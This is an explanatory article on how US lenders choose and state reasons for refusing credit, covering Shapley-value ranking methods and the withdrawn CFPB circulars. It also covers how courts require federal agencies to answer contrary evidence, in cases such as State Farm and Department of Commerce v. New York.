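Account age is the top reason if the lender compares the applicant's points with the maximum, but late payments come first and account age last if it compares them with the points of applicants who just passed. The maximum is misleading here because hardly anyone needs it to pass. Applicants who just passed earned only 28 of the 70 points for account age, so the refused applicant was close to them on that factor and fell behind mostly on others. An applicant told about account age can do little except wait, while one told about late payments can check the record for errors or start paying on time.

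The commentary accepts both averages as benchmarks, along with any other method that produces "substantially similar" results to either. It doesn't mention the maximum, so a lender using the maximum would have to show that its results are substantially similar, and for this applicant they aren't. If the notice had room for only two reasons, a lender using either average would give late payments and utilisation, in an order that depends on which average it used. A lender using the maximum would replace late payments with account age. Yet Nair and colleagues, who worked at the bank Wells Fargo, describe comparison with maximum or near-maximum values as common practice. They suggest that a percentile such as the median would be more reasonable.

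### Shapley values and machine-learning models

On a scorecard, each factor's points stay the same regardless of what else is in the file. In a machine-learning model, one factor can matter more or less depending on another, so the lender can't simply subtract one column from another. Nair and colleagues adapted the Shapley value, a method from game theory that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains of a joint effort among the players.

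The lender picks a reference applicant who would be approved, then changes that applicant's factors one at a time to match the refused applicant's, recording how much each change raises the predicted risk. Suppose the reference applicant has a risk score of 0. High utilisation alone raises it to 1, late payments alone raise it to 2, and both together raise it to 5. Utilisation adds 1 if changed first and 3 if changed second, an average of 2. Late payments add 2 if changed first and 4 if changed second, an average of 3. The averages add up to the full difference of 5, and the factors with the largest averages become the reasons. On an ordinary scorecard, this method gives the same gaps as simple subtraction.

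Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) report in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that Wells Fargo later applied for a patent on the procedure. They show that splitting joint effects this way can hide the factor an applicant most needs to know about. In their example, a short credit history and high utilisation add 4 points to the risk score only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method assigns 2 points to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting the utilisation figure alone would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either named factor. If that figure was a reporting error, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

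Regulation B requires lenders to give the "principal" reasons for a refusal but doesn't specify how to rank them. Ranking factors by how much the result would change if each were removed on its own can miss some reasons. If either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty, removing only one changes nothing, so this method would identify neither as a reason.

The choice of reference applicant matters as much here as it did on the scorecard. Shanklin and colleagues argue for one near the approval line, because the notice should explain why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them, and the applicant needs to know how they missed the standard. The commentary's first benchmark is consistent with this choice, but even applicants near the line can differ widely.

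Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured the effect of this choice. Sudjianto had also worked on the Wells Fargo method. They simulated credit records, trained a model to predict default and set it to refuse the riskiest 20% of applicants. They then compared each refused applicant in their sample with 50 who had narrowly passed, chosen either at random or because they were similar to the applicant according to the model. Switching between the two groups changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula, which they had written themselves, changed the leading reason for only about 7%. Even when a model is accurate, an applicant's main reason can therefore change with the comparison group.

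They describe one applicant in detail, chosen because the switch was unusually large. This person had an account more than 90 days late, was using 53% of their available revolving credit (mostly credit cards), and had a credit history of more than 24 years. In the table, positive numbers count against the applicant and negative numbers in their favour.

| Factor | Compared with random applicants who narrowly passed | Compared with similar applicants who narrowly passed |
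|---|---|---|
| Late payments | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Length of credit history | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Recent credit applications | −0.18 | +0.02 |
| Instalment debt | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Public records | −0.13 | 0.00 |

The random group used 53% of its credit on average, like the applicant, but only 54% of its members had any late payments, so the applicant's late payments stood out. Everyone in the similar group had late payments, but the group used only 27% of its credit, so the applicant's use of revolving credit stood out. Drawing at random is closer to the commentary's wording, which refers to the average of all applicants at or slightly above the passing score.

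The first column also shows how little an applicant can learn from a factor's name. Length of credit history comes second, so a notice with two reasons would include it. The applicant's long history counted against them because Sudjianto and Burakov built their simulation so that a long history was riskier when combined with heavy borrowing. The stated reason would be accurate, but the lender would not have to say whether the history was too long or too short. Someone with 24 years of credit would probably assume that the lender had made a mistake.

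The negative numbers in that column represent favourable evidence that other factors outweighed. A lender that chooses its reasons this way has already calculated how much each favourable factor helped, but it does not have to report those figures. Requiring disclosure would cost lenders little. But this would help the bakery only if the model had an input for the accountant's letter, because the calculation divides the score only among the model's inputs.

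Sudjianto and Burakov calculate the strength of evidence separately from these figures, as a likelihood ratio. This is the change in the odds of default from learning one fact when the rest of the file is already known. If applicants with otherwise identical files default 10% of the time, and this applicant's credit use raises the estimate to 20%, the odds have risen by a factor of 2.25, whichever group the lender uses for comparison. For the applicant in the table, learning about their revolving credit nearly tripled the odds of default. But in the comparison with random applicants, their revolving credit counted slightly in their favour, so the notice would omit it. A principal reason describes how an applicant differs from people who were approved, but doesn't measure how much the lender learned from each piece of evidence.

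### The withdrawn circulars

In Circular 2022-03, one of two guidance documents on machine-learning models, the CFPB said that lenders still had to give specific reasons for a refusal even if their model was too complex for them to identify any. Failing to understand the model was no defence, and lenders could not use a model that left them unable to give accurate reasons. A footnote added that methods for explaining a model after the fact only approximate it, so lenders had to be able to check the approximation. A language model's explanation of its own decision needs checking for the same reason.

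In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB said that lenders could not tick the nearest reason on the checklist in Regulation B's sample forms if it was not the real one. If a model refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be inadequate. If a lender cut a credit limit because of where a customer shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop or goods.

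Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, together with 65 other guidance documents, in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The CFPB said it wanted only guidance that was necessary and reduced the burden on firms, that it was cutting back enforcement, and that nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. It offered no specific criticism of either circular and described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final".

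The withdrawal changed less than it might seem, because the circulars had never bound lenders and much of their content restated rules that remain.

| Point in the circulars | Does it still have a basis in the rules? |
|---|---|
| Lenders must give specific and accurate principal reasons, whatever technology they use | Yes. The Act and Regulation B require the reasons and make no exception for complex models |
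| Ticking the nearest reason on a sample form is not enough | Yes. The notes to the sample forms in Regulation B make the same point |
| Lenders must be able to check after-the-fact explanations of a model | Only indirectly, through the requirement that reasons be accurate |
| "Insufficient projected income" and "purchasing history" are probably inadequate in the examples given | Only indirectly, through the requirement that reasons be specific |

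The CFPB amended Regulation B twice in 2026 without changing the duty to give reasons. The smaller amendment revised the rules for collecting data on small-business lending. The larger one took effect on 21 July. According to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, it removes liability under the regulation for neutral practices that disadvantage a protected group, narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by the National Consumer Law Center, strongly opposes these changes but confirms that the section on adverse action notices is untouched. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to overturn the larger amendment.

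Enforcement of these rules is less certain than their wording. The CFPB said in its withdrawal notice that it would reduce its enforcement to what statutes require, and noted that other federal agencies and the states share many of its powers. Lenders must also keep the records of a credit application after they decide it, generally for 25 months, or 12 for business credit, as Consumer Compliance Outlook explains. If the bakery complained in time, an investigator could still find the accountant's letter in the file, though it would show only that the lender had received it.

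## What credit-denial notices achieved and how lenders evaded the duty

Congress required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit in order to deter discrimination, teach applicants where they fell short and expose errors. There is little evidence that the notices did any of this. The notices' failings are easier to document than their benefits, which are hard to isolate because other rules with the same aims were introduced at about the same time.

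### Discrimination

Until the 1970s, American mortgage lenders commonly ignored half of a wife's income when a couple applied for a loan. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 made it illegal to discount this evidence. *It Takes Two to Borrow* (Bartscher, 2020) treated the change as a natural experiment and found that it led married couples with working wives to borrow substantially more and own homes more often. More married women also took jobs, which strengthened both effects. But lenders had to count the income whether or not they explained their decisions, so these effects came from the ban and are not evidence that notices work.

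Comparing lending before and after the duty can't separate the effect of requiring reasons from the effect of banning racial discrimination, because the 1976 amendment that required reasons also extended the Act's ban to race. *Do We Still Need the Equal Credit Opportunity Act?* (Ritter, 2012) describes other changes that would complicate the comparison. Lenders moved from loan officers' judgement towards automated scores, attitudes probably shifted, and older civil rights laws already prohibited some of the same conduct. Discrimination is also hard to measure. Researchers rarely find two applicants who differ only in race, and the terms of a loan depend partly on what the borrower asked for and what the loan officer suggested. Default rates are ambiguous too, because in one model that Ritter discusses, enforcement pushes lenders to accept weaker applicants from a group with lower average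 creditworthiness, so more defaults in that group could mean that the law is working.

Some discrimination would survive even if every notice were honest. Ritter gives the example of a lender that spends more effort helping white applicants resolve problems in their credit histories. The lender refuses a minority applicant who got no such help, and truthfully gives the problem in the credit history as the reason. White applicants had a better chance to answer the evidence, but an applicant who sees only one refusal can't detect this unfairness.

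Federal examiners did detect disparities by comparing many applicants at once. CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) reports that Black and Hispanic applicants fared worse than white applicants at credit card lenders, in both approvals and pricing, and that the lenders' scoring models contributed. For most of the models they reviewed, the examiners found alternatives that appeared to narrow the gaps meaningfully while predicting about as well. The report gives no figures and covers only selected lenders, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are. But these lenders still had them almost fifty years after reasons became mandatory.

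### What applicants learned

Lenders doubt that applicants understand the reasons they receive. In a survey of 200 lenders by the credit scoring company VantageScore, more than 75% worried that consumers did not understand the disclosures, and only 10% said their customers understood the reason codes well (CNNMoney, 2014). These are lenders' opinions, and they concern the codes that accompany a credit score. For a convincing test, researchers would show notices to refused applicants, ask them what they would do next and follow their later borrowing.

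In 2020 the CFPB invited industry teams to design better notices, and the teams proposed features that Regulation B does not require. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook, some teams wanted to tell applicants how to improve their chances next time, and others proposed chatbots or customised videos.

A rise in credit-report disputes after refusals might not show that the duty to give reasons exposes errors, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act separately entitles refused consumers to a free report and a chance to correct it. Applicants may not even receive the statement of reasons and the Act's notice separately. Federal Reserve examiners advised lenders to combine them, according to a webinar summary in Consumer Finance Monitor (2025), a law firm's publication. The examiners also said that the most common violation of the Act's notice rules was leaving out the credit score information.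 Some lenders wrongly believed they had to disclose it only when the score was the sole or main basis for the refusal.

Neither law does much about errors outside the credit file, such as a lender failing to read the bakery's letter.

### Stock phrases, pretexts and untested methods

According to the examiners in the webinar, lenders frequently give reasons that are inaccurate or too vague, such as "credit score below bank policy" or "outside of risk tolerance". Lenders can also go wrong by relying on the 23 stock reasons on Regulation B's sample form. In one of the examiners' scenarios, a bank refuses someone because another lender had written off that person's unpaid card debt. The form lists "poor credit performance with us", which is close but false, and would lead the applicant to look for the problem at the wrong bank. The bank should write in "charge-off" instead.

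A stock reason can also be accurate but too broad to be useful. The examiners approve of "excessive obligations in relation to income" for an applicant whose debts exceed the bank's limit. The applicant doesn't learn what the limit is or how far they exceeded it.

The examiners gave no violation rates, and much of this may be carelessness. But Asurity's *Accuracy of Adverse Action Notices*, a compliance vendor's account, describes a CFPB consent order against a card lender that rejected applicants for suspected fraud or credit abuse but told them other reasons. Employees' internal messages showed that the stated reasons were pretexts, which applicants could not have known from the notices.

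Other lenders gave reasons without knowing whether they were accurate. CFPB examiners found that auto lenders whose scoring models in some cases used more than a thousand inputs had not validated that their methods for picking reasons from these models produced accurate results. The examiners did not report that the reasons were wrong.

### Reasons without recourse

Lenders can name factors that counted against applicants even when the applicants could not get approved by changing them. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, call these "reasons without recourse" and measured how often they occur. They trained models on three public lending datasets to predict who would repay, then used two popular methods to generate up to four reasons for each person the models refused. SHAP is based on Shapley values, like the Wells Fargo method, and LIME fits a simple model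 to the complex model's behaviour around a single applicant.

Cheon and colleagues call a factor responsive if changing it alone could turn a refusal into an approval. They ruled out only changes that nobody could make, such as becoming younger, so real applicants would have fewer options than the study assumed. The table gives their results for SHAP with logistic regression, a simple model, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The last column leaves out people who had no responsive factor, since no list of reasons could have included one.

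| Dataset and model | Refused applicants whom no single change could help | Explanations with no responsive factor | Explanations that missed one when it existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity loans, logistic regression | 59% | 77% | 45% |
| Home equity loans, XGBoost | 75% | 82% | 30% |
| German credit, logistic regression | 26% | 100% | 100% |
| German credit, XGBoost | 32% | 99% | 99% |
| Give Me Credit, logistic regression | 28% | 47% | 27% |
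| Give Me Credit, XGBoost | 24% | 43% | 25% |

LIME's explanations contained no responsive factor in 42–100% of cases. The German results are extreme partly because applicants could change only 9 of the 36 inputs. When the researchers removed unchangeable inputs from consideration, 35% of the SHAP explanations for the German logistic regression included a responsive factor, up from none. On the home equity data, the same step raised the share only from 23% to 30%.

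Researchers built these models, and no lender sent the explanations to anyone. The results still show that the educational aim can fail even when a lender follows a respectable method. But part of the failure comes from the models themselves. On the home equity data, 53% of the applicants XGBoost refused could not have reversed the result through any feasible change, even by changing several things at once.

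The researchers propose choosing reasons by a responsiveness score, which is the share of possible changes to a factor that would lead to approval. In their example, a model refuses a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. It would approve this person with two loans or none, but not with one, so two of the three possible changes work and the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always works, so that factor scores 1. Age scores 0. The lender would list the lack of a guarantor first and the number of loans second.

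If every factor scores 0, the applicant either needs to change several things together or can't succeed at all. Cheon and colleagues suggest warning applicants in the first group that factors may interact. They suggest withholding the explanation from those in the second and alerting the model's developers or a regulator. Alerting someone is sensible, but Regulation B also entitles applicants who can't qualify to reasons, and they may have the most cause to ask for them.

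Even a responsive factor can mislead if the notice omits the direction or size of the change needed. In a more detailed version of the Give Me Credit data, one applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66%, rejected them at 55%, and approved them again at anything below about 50%. Another applicant earned 4,100 a month, and the only change in income that would have qualified them was a drop of at least 581. SHAP and LIME named at least one factor that was responsive, stayed responsive beyond some threshold, and worked in the direction most people would expect in fewer than 7% of explanations.

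In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) thought it unrealistic that a real credit model would learn, or be allowed to learn, to reward a lower income. They may still be right about real lenders, who can restrict their models to prevent this. But Cheon and colleagues' model learned to do it from ordinary loan data without anyone intending it to.

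### Choosing a convenient explanation

One short list of reasons can't reliably both help an applicant get approved next time and expose discrimination. Barocas and colleagues point out that if a lender explains a refusal by listing the changes that would be easiest for the applicant to make, it can hide that the decision depended largely on something the applicant can't change, such as race. The applicant may then believe that the outcome was under their control. The responsiveness score has the same weakness, because it gives a factor like age a 0 however heavily the model relied on it.

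The lender has to make other choices that the applicant never sees. To say which shortfall is larger, it must put factors such as income and time in a job on a common scale. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender that uses its data to equate an extra year in a job with $5,000 of income, and a competitor whose data lead it to use $10,000. The same applicant could get "income" as a reason from one and "length of employment" from the other. The lender also has to ignore how factors affect each other in real life. Someone refused for low income might move to a better-paid job and then be refused because they had just started it.

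The rules largely let lenders decide how to group and rank the inputs behind a refusal, so a lender could keep an embarrassing factor out of its notices. Suppose a model relies partly on shopping data. For one refused applicant, credit utilisation adds 2.0 to the risk score, late payments 1.8, account age 1.2 and recent credit inquiries 1.0. Three shopping inputs (the type of shop, its location and the time of purchase) add 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. If the lender ranks each input separately and gives four reasons, shopping doesn't appear. If it groups the shopping inputs, they add 2.5 and become the leading reason.

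Grouping inputs is a normal part of the process. Shanklin and colleagues explain that the Wells Fargo method combines related inputs into factors that a lender can communicate to applicants. A thousand inputs can be grouped in a great many ways. A lender could try several groupings, benchmarks and explanation methods on past refusals, then adopt the combination that produced the fewest mentions of shopping. It could defend each choice on technical grounds and apply the result consistently to everyone.

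None of this proves that lenders pick convenient explanation methods. The card lender in the consent order used a cruder method, which its employees' messages revealed. A lender that picked a convenient explanation method would leave less evidence, because every lender has to choose one. To catch it, an examiner would need to see the alternatives the lender had tried, or rerun the refusals with other methods and check whether the reasons changed.

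The official examples are little help in judging these methods. CFPB's *Innovation spotlight*, a since-archived post, dates the examples to 1982 and acknowledges uncertainty about how they apply to AI models. Barocas and colleagues found it unclear whether firms use them.

### The models lenders avoided

The duty may have affected how lenders built their models more than what applicants learned. A lender that must give its reasons has grounds to avoid variables it would be ashamed to name and models it can't explain. In *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) quotes an officer at one lender, who said developers have to ask themselves, "Are you comfortable telling the world that this is what you're relying on?"

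O'Shaughnessy concludes that the rules strongly shaped how lenders used algorithms. They made lenders more cautious, may have steered them towards models that are easier to interpret, and created a market for tools designed to comply. The CFPB's archived post gives this some support. It suggests that uncertainty about the rules, including those on notices, "may be slowing" the adoption of AI in credit decisions.

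That is plausible, but the evidence is one officer's account, an analyst's judgement and a regulator's guess. The auto lenders' behaviour is evidence against a strong effect, since they adopted models with more than a thousand inputs before checking that they could explain them. Caution is also not always good for applicants. The CFPB estimated that 26 million Americans had no credit record and another 19 million had too little history for a score, and it hoped that AI models could assess some of them. If the duty kept useful models out, some of these people may have gone without credit they could have repaid.

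The duty's effect on enforcement is easier to see. Because lenders must give accurate reasons, examiners could order the auto lenders to test their methods without first proving that any particular reason was false. The lenders then changed their policies and submitted reports on the testing. No refused applicant could have made them do this. Examiners were still reviewing the reports in January 2025, four months before the CFPB withdrew the circulars that the examiners had cited.

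## How courts make government agencies answer contrary evidence

Unlike lenders, federal agencies in the United States have to answer important evidence against their decisions. If an agency refused the bakery a grant, the bakery could get a court to set aside the refusal by showing that the accountant's letter mattered and that the agency had not answered it. The bakery would not have to prove that it deserved the money.

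Courts require federal agencies to answer contrary evidence, though no general statute spells out this duty. Judges developed it from a few short provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law on how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them.

| Provision | When it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Section 553(c) | An agency makes a general rule | A concise statement of the rule's basis and purpose |
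| Section 555(e) | An agency denies a written request | A brief statement of the grounds, unless the denial explains itself or confirms an earlier one |
| Section 557(c) | An agency decides after a formal hearing | Findings, conclusions and reasons on every material issue of fact, law or discretion |
| Section 706 | Someone challenges the decision in court | The court reviews the whole record and sets the decision aside if it is arbitrary or, after a formal hearing, if substantial evidence does not support it |

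The agency gathers material, including anything the people affected submit, then decides and states its reasons. If someone sues, the agency gives the court the administrative record, which is the material it had when it decided. The judges normally hear no new witnesses. They compare the reasons with the record, and if the explanation is inadequate, they usually order a remand, which sends the decision back to the agency to make or explain again. The agency may then reach the same result for better reasons.

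### Both sides of the record

In the 1940s, some courts upheld an agency's finding if they found enough evidence for it, however much evidence pointed the other way. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Universal Camera v. NLRB* (1951), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Judicial Review of Administrative Action*. The National Labor Relations Board had ordered a company to take back an employee, finding that it had dismissed him for testifying in a labour case. The Court held that judges assessing the evidence for such a finding must consider "whatever in the record fairly detracts from its weight", including the report of the Board's hearing examiner, whose findings the Board had rejected.

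The Court also barred judges from overruling the Board's choice between two fairly conflicting views just because they would have chosen differently. An agency may therefore find that some evidence outweighs other evidence, but a reviewing court will look at both.

The Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Chenery* (1943) that an agency's lawyers cannot supply missing reasons in court. If they could, this review would achieve little. The Securities and Exchange Commission had barred a company's managers from benefiting from shares they bought during its reorganisation, citing principles that courts had established. The Court thought the Commission had misread those principles, and refused to uphold the order on other grounds that the Commission might have used. The Commission then reached the same result based on its own experience, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

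Courts also apply the rule against post hoc rationalisation (reasons made up after the decision) to agency heads. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ended DACA, a programme that protected people from deportation if they had been brought to the country as children. Nine months later, after a court had found the department's explanation inadequate, a new Secretary issued a memo with further reasons. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court refused to consider the new reasons. The department could elaborate on its original grounds or make a fresh decision, but it could not defend the old decision on new grounds. If the same rule applied to lenders, they could not rely on an explanation that an agent first wrote after the bakery complained.

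### The seat-belt case

The leading case on unanswered evidence is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), in which the Supreme Court reviewed a decision to abandon a car safety rule. In 1977 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seat belts, which are attached to the door and need no fastening. It estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, and assumed that 60% of new cars would have airbags. By 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of cars, mostly belts that owners could detach and leave detached. NHTSA concluded that it could no longer predict much of an increase in belt use, so it withdrew the rule before it took effect, and insurers sued.

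The record contained figures from cars that already had detachable automatic belts. Some of these cars also had an interlock, which stopped the car from starting unless the belt was connected.

| Cars | Use of manual belts | Use of automatic belts |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Rabbits, with interlock | 34% | 84% |
| Chevrolet Chevettes, 1978–79, with interlock | 34% | 72% |
| Chevrolet Chevettes, 1980, without interlock | 31% | 70% |

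The appeals court said the rule would justify its cost if belt use rose by 13 percentage points. NHTSA said it could not reliably predict a rise of even 5. It discounted the field figures because of the interlocks, and because people who chose these cars might not be typical drivers. The 1980 Chevettes seem to weaken the interlock argument, but the Supreme Court accepted NHTSA's decision to discount the figures. The agency had given a reason, and how far a field study applies to other drivers is a question for its experts.

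The Court faulted NHTSA for ignoring an argument that did not depend on those figures. A driver has to fasten a manual belt on every trip, but a detached automatic belt needs reconnecting only once and, if left alone, works on every later trip. Forgetfulness and laziness would therefore tend to keep an automatic belt in use. NHTSA's own surveys showed that more people went without belts because they forgot or found them a bother than because they objected to them, and that 20–50% of motorists wore belts some of the time. These occasional users might well become regular ones with automatic belts. NHTSA had not commented on the attitude surveys when it withdrew the rule. The Court held that NHTSA had to address the possibility that belt use would rise, without deciding that it would.

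NHTSA's treatment of airbags was worse, because it withdrew the whole rule without discussing whether to require them. Airbags were the obvious alternative if detachable belts didn't work, and NHTSA had never questioned that airbags saved lives. In court, the rule's opponents said airbags would be difficult to install in small cars and might be unpopular. The justices refused to consider these points because NHTSA had not relied on them. They also found that the agency had not adequately explained why it rejected automatic belts that owners could not detach.

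All nine justices agreed about airbags and non-detachable belts, but split five to four on detachable belts. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the four, thought NHTSA's explanation was "by no means a model" but adequate. He added that a newly elected administration could reasonably weigh costs and benefits differently. The justices disagreed about how much explanation is enough once an agency has said something relevant, and later cases have not settled the question.

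Under State Farm, courts normally treat an agency's rule as arbitrary if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to be explained by expertise or a difference of view. Pierce (2026) quotes the full list in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*.

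### Evidence ignored

Many of the decisions applying this test come from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears a large share of challenges to agencies. Its decision in *Butte County, California v. Hogen* (2010) is close to the bakery's case, because the agency had received a document and gave no sign of having considered it. A Native American tribe wanted to open a casino on land it had bought, but could do so only if it had a historical connection to the land. A government lawyer concluded in 2003 that it did. In 2006 the county sent the Interior Department a historian's report arguing that the tribe descended from a mixed group of ranch workers, many of them from other tribes. The department replied that it was "not inclined to revisit" the question because its own lawyers had agreed with the 2003 opinion.

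Those lawyers had never seen the report, and the department didn't make its final decision until 2008. The court held that the reply broke section 555(e), because it contained no reasoning, and section 706, because refusing to consider relevant evidence is arbitrary. Judge Rogers dissented because she thought the reply was self-explanatory, since the report covered only a narrow part of the tribe's history and didn't challenge the main expert studies. The majority answered that the department had never given that reason for rejecting the report, though it might have been a good one. The department later reconsidered and again found in the tribe's favour (D.C. Circuit, 2018).

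An agency can also use only the parts of a document that help its case. In 2018 the same court reviewed the Environmental Protection Agency's decision to put a polluted site in Indianapolis on its priority list for clean-up. The site qualified only if two underground layers of water were connected, which would give it a score of 50 against a threshold of 28.5. Genuine Parts, which owned part of the site, pointed out that diagrams in studies the EPA itself had cited showed a band of clay between the layers. The EPA replied with data from two wells but didn't address the diagrams until its lawyers offered an explanation in court. That was too late, and the court struck down the listing.

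An agency's reply can also sound relevant but fail to answer the argument. In *Western Union Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (1988), the company complained that it was paying too large a share of the cost of certain telephone equipment. The Commission answered that the equipment was used in the service Western Union bought. Nobody disputed that, but the question was how much of the cost belonged to that service. The Commission also said, wrongly, that it had already dealt with another of the company's arguments in an earlier order. The court sent the decision back to the Commission.

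### Evidence discounted

An agency may disbelieve a witness, but it has to address what the witness said. In the D.C. Circuit's *Morall v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2005), the agency had revoked psychiatrist Kathy Morall's permission to dispense controlled drugs. Morall admitted that her record-keeping was poor. The official who made the final decision said that the poor records alone might have deserved a milder penalty, but revoked her permission on the grounds that she had "lied" to investigators.

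The agency said Morall had lied by calling a patient her uncle. She testified that her family called him "Uncle Carl" because he had been like a relative for twenty years. The agency also said she had falsely claimed to see patients at home. She testified that she had said only that she was taking care of patients from home, and the judge who heard the witnesses believed her. In its final decision, the agency mentioned neither her explanations nor the judge's findings. The court set the revocation aside, holding that the agency could not call her a liar while ignoring her testimony on each supposed lie. It did not decide whether Morall was honest, which it said was not its job.

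The Supreme Court dealt with a subtler kind of discounting in 1998, in a case brought by Allentown Mack, a truck dealership. An employer could poll its workers about their union only if it had a reasonable doubt that most of them supported it. The Labor Board seemed to accept that seven of Allentown's 32 workers had said things suggesting they didn't support the union. A night-shift mechanic had also told a manager that the whole shift, five or six people, didn't want the union, and a union shop steward had said the union would lose a vote. The Board gave the mechanic's and steward's statements no weight, partly because nobody had shown how the men knew what their colleagues thought.

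Allentown needed only grounds for doubting that the union had a majority, not proof that it had lost one, so that objection fails. With seven workers against, the union could have a majority only if at least 17 of the other 25 supported it. The Court held that the two statements would make anyone doubt that it had that much support. The Board had discounted the statements by applying the wrong standard, in effect demanding more proof than its own rule required.

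The Board argued that it had treated such statements the same way for years, but the Court answered that consistency didn't help. An agency may openly adopt a rule that excludes a type of evidence, which courts can then review, but it may not announce one standard and apply a stricter one by regularly undervaluing the evidence. A lender that tells its AI agent to give little weight to letters from applicants' accountants could likewise publish that policy or apply it unseen. Justice Breyer, writing for the four justices who dissented from this part of the decision, argued that the majority had misread the Board's test, which required an "objective" doubt, and had replaced the Board's knowledge of workplaces with its own view of the evidence.

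### What agencies can leave unanswered

In the Indianapolis case, the D.C. Circuit repeated its established test, which requires an agency to answer comments that would change its proposed rule if they were true. This is very close to the definition of material evidence. An agency that receives thousands of comments therefore does not have to answer every fact and opinion in them, only those that could have affected the result. Some programmes, such as disability benefits, have had stricter rules about particular kinds of evidence.

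Judges also defer to agencies on technical questions. Genuine Parts had also complained that the EPA counted nearby drinking-water wells as at risk even though groundwater seemed to flow away from them. The court sided with the EPA on this point because the agency had followed a standard formula based on distance, and had explained that measuring the flow accurately would cost too much for a first screening of sites. The EPA had to address the diagrams, but it didn't have to use the most accurate method. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court said that judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes scientific predictions within its expertise. It upheld the nuclear regulator's assumption that buried waste would release no radiation, because the regulator had acknowledged the uncertainty. In *Seven County Infrastructure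 Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Court told lower courts to defer substantially to agencies on the scope and detail of environmental reviews.

The duty generally covers evidence the agency has, not evidence it never looked for. In a judgment applying Morall, the D.C. Circuit (2026) rejected a challenge to a Drug Enforcement Administration sanction. The petitioner had not shown that the agency ignored anything in the record, and had cited no authority requiring it to search for evidence the parties had not presented. This works reasonably well in a hearing, where each side has a reason to bring its best evidence. It would work badly for an AI agent that does its own research, since nobody would submit the documents its searches missed. State Farm is a little more demanding, since under it an agency that withdraws a rule because of uncertainty should generally explain why it did so without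 first searching for more evidence.

### When the stated reason is a pretext

Agencies can also evade the duty by giving a respectable reason that had nothing to do with the decision. The Supreme Court case *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) concerned Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's decision to ask about citizenship on the 2020 census. His stated reason was that the Justice Department had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

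Ross discussed the main objection, that the question might stop some households from responding, and explained why he thought better data was worth the risk. Five justices found his explanation reasonable and supported by the evidence. A different majority then sent the decision back because the voting-rights reason appeared to be "contrived". Only Chief Justice Roberts was in both majorities. The explanation would have survived if the judges had applied only the usual tests of evidence and reasoning.

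The courts looked further because of an unusual series of disclosures. The government first gave the trial court a record that included the Justice Department's request. It then added a memo in which Ross said he had been considering the question since early 2017 and had asked whether the Justice Department would make the request. The challengers argued that the record must be incomplete, and the trial court ordered the government to complete it. The new documents showed that Ross had begun work on the question within a week of taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His staff had tried to get a request from the Department of Homeland Security and from an immigration office before they approached the Justice Department's civil rights lawyers.

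Courts rarely see evidence of officials' real reasons, because the agency compiles its own record and judges normally consider only that record and the reasons the agency gave at the time. Judges may inquire into what officials were really thinking only after a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". Most challengers would need internal documents to make that showing, but they can't demand the documents until they have made it. In the census case, the Supreme Court thought the trial judge had ordered the wider inquiry too early, though the completed record later justified it.

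Courts also have reasons of principle not to examine officials' motives. Officials often take office with policies they already favour, and the Court saw nothing improper in that, or in asking staff to find a legal basis for those policies. A decision may also have unstated reasons. The census case was unusual because the only stated reason seemed not to be a reason at all. Justice Alito would have considered only the stated reasons. WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt* quotes him as writing that judges had no authority to ask whether they were Ross's "only reasons or his real reasons". Other dissenters feared that the ruling would invite challenges based purely on pretext, according to Ballotpedia's *Department of Commerce v. New York*.

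SCOTUSblog noted on the day of the decision that the government could try again with a better explanation, but the deadline for printing the forms was close. The 2020 census did not include the question.

### Deciding without a decisive reason

Some scholars think courts already ask agencies for too much reasoning. In *Thin rationality review*, Gersen and Vermeule argue that an agency can be rational even when it can't show that its choice was the best. Suppose a regulator must set a safety limit at one of two levels, and a study to decide between them would take five years and cost more than a mistake would. The regulator has a good reason to choose now, but no decisive reason to prefer either level. Gersen and Vermeule call the reason to choose now "second-order" because it concerns how to decide rather than what to decide. They think courts should strike down a decision only if the agency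 can't justify it even as a response to its limited time and knowledge.
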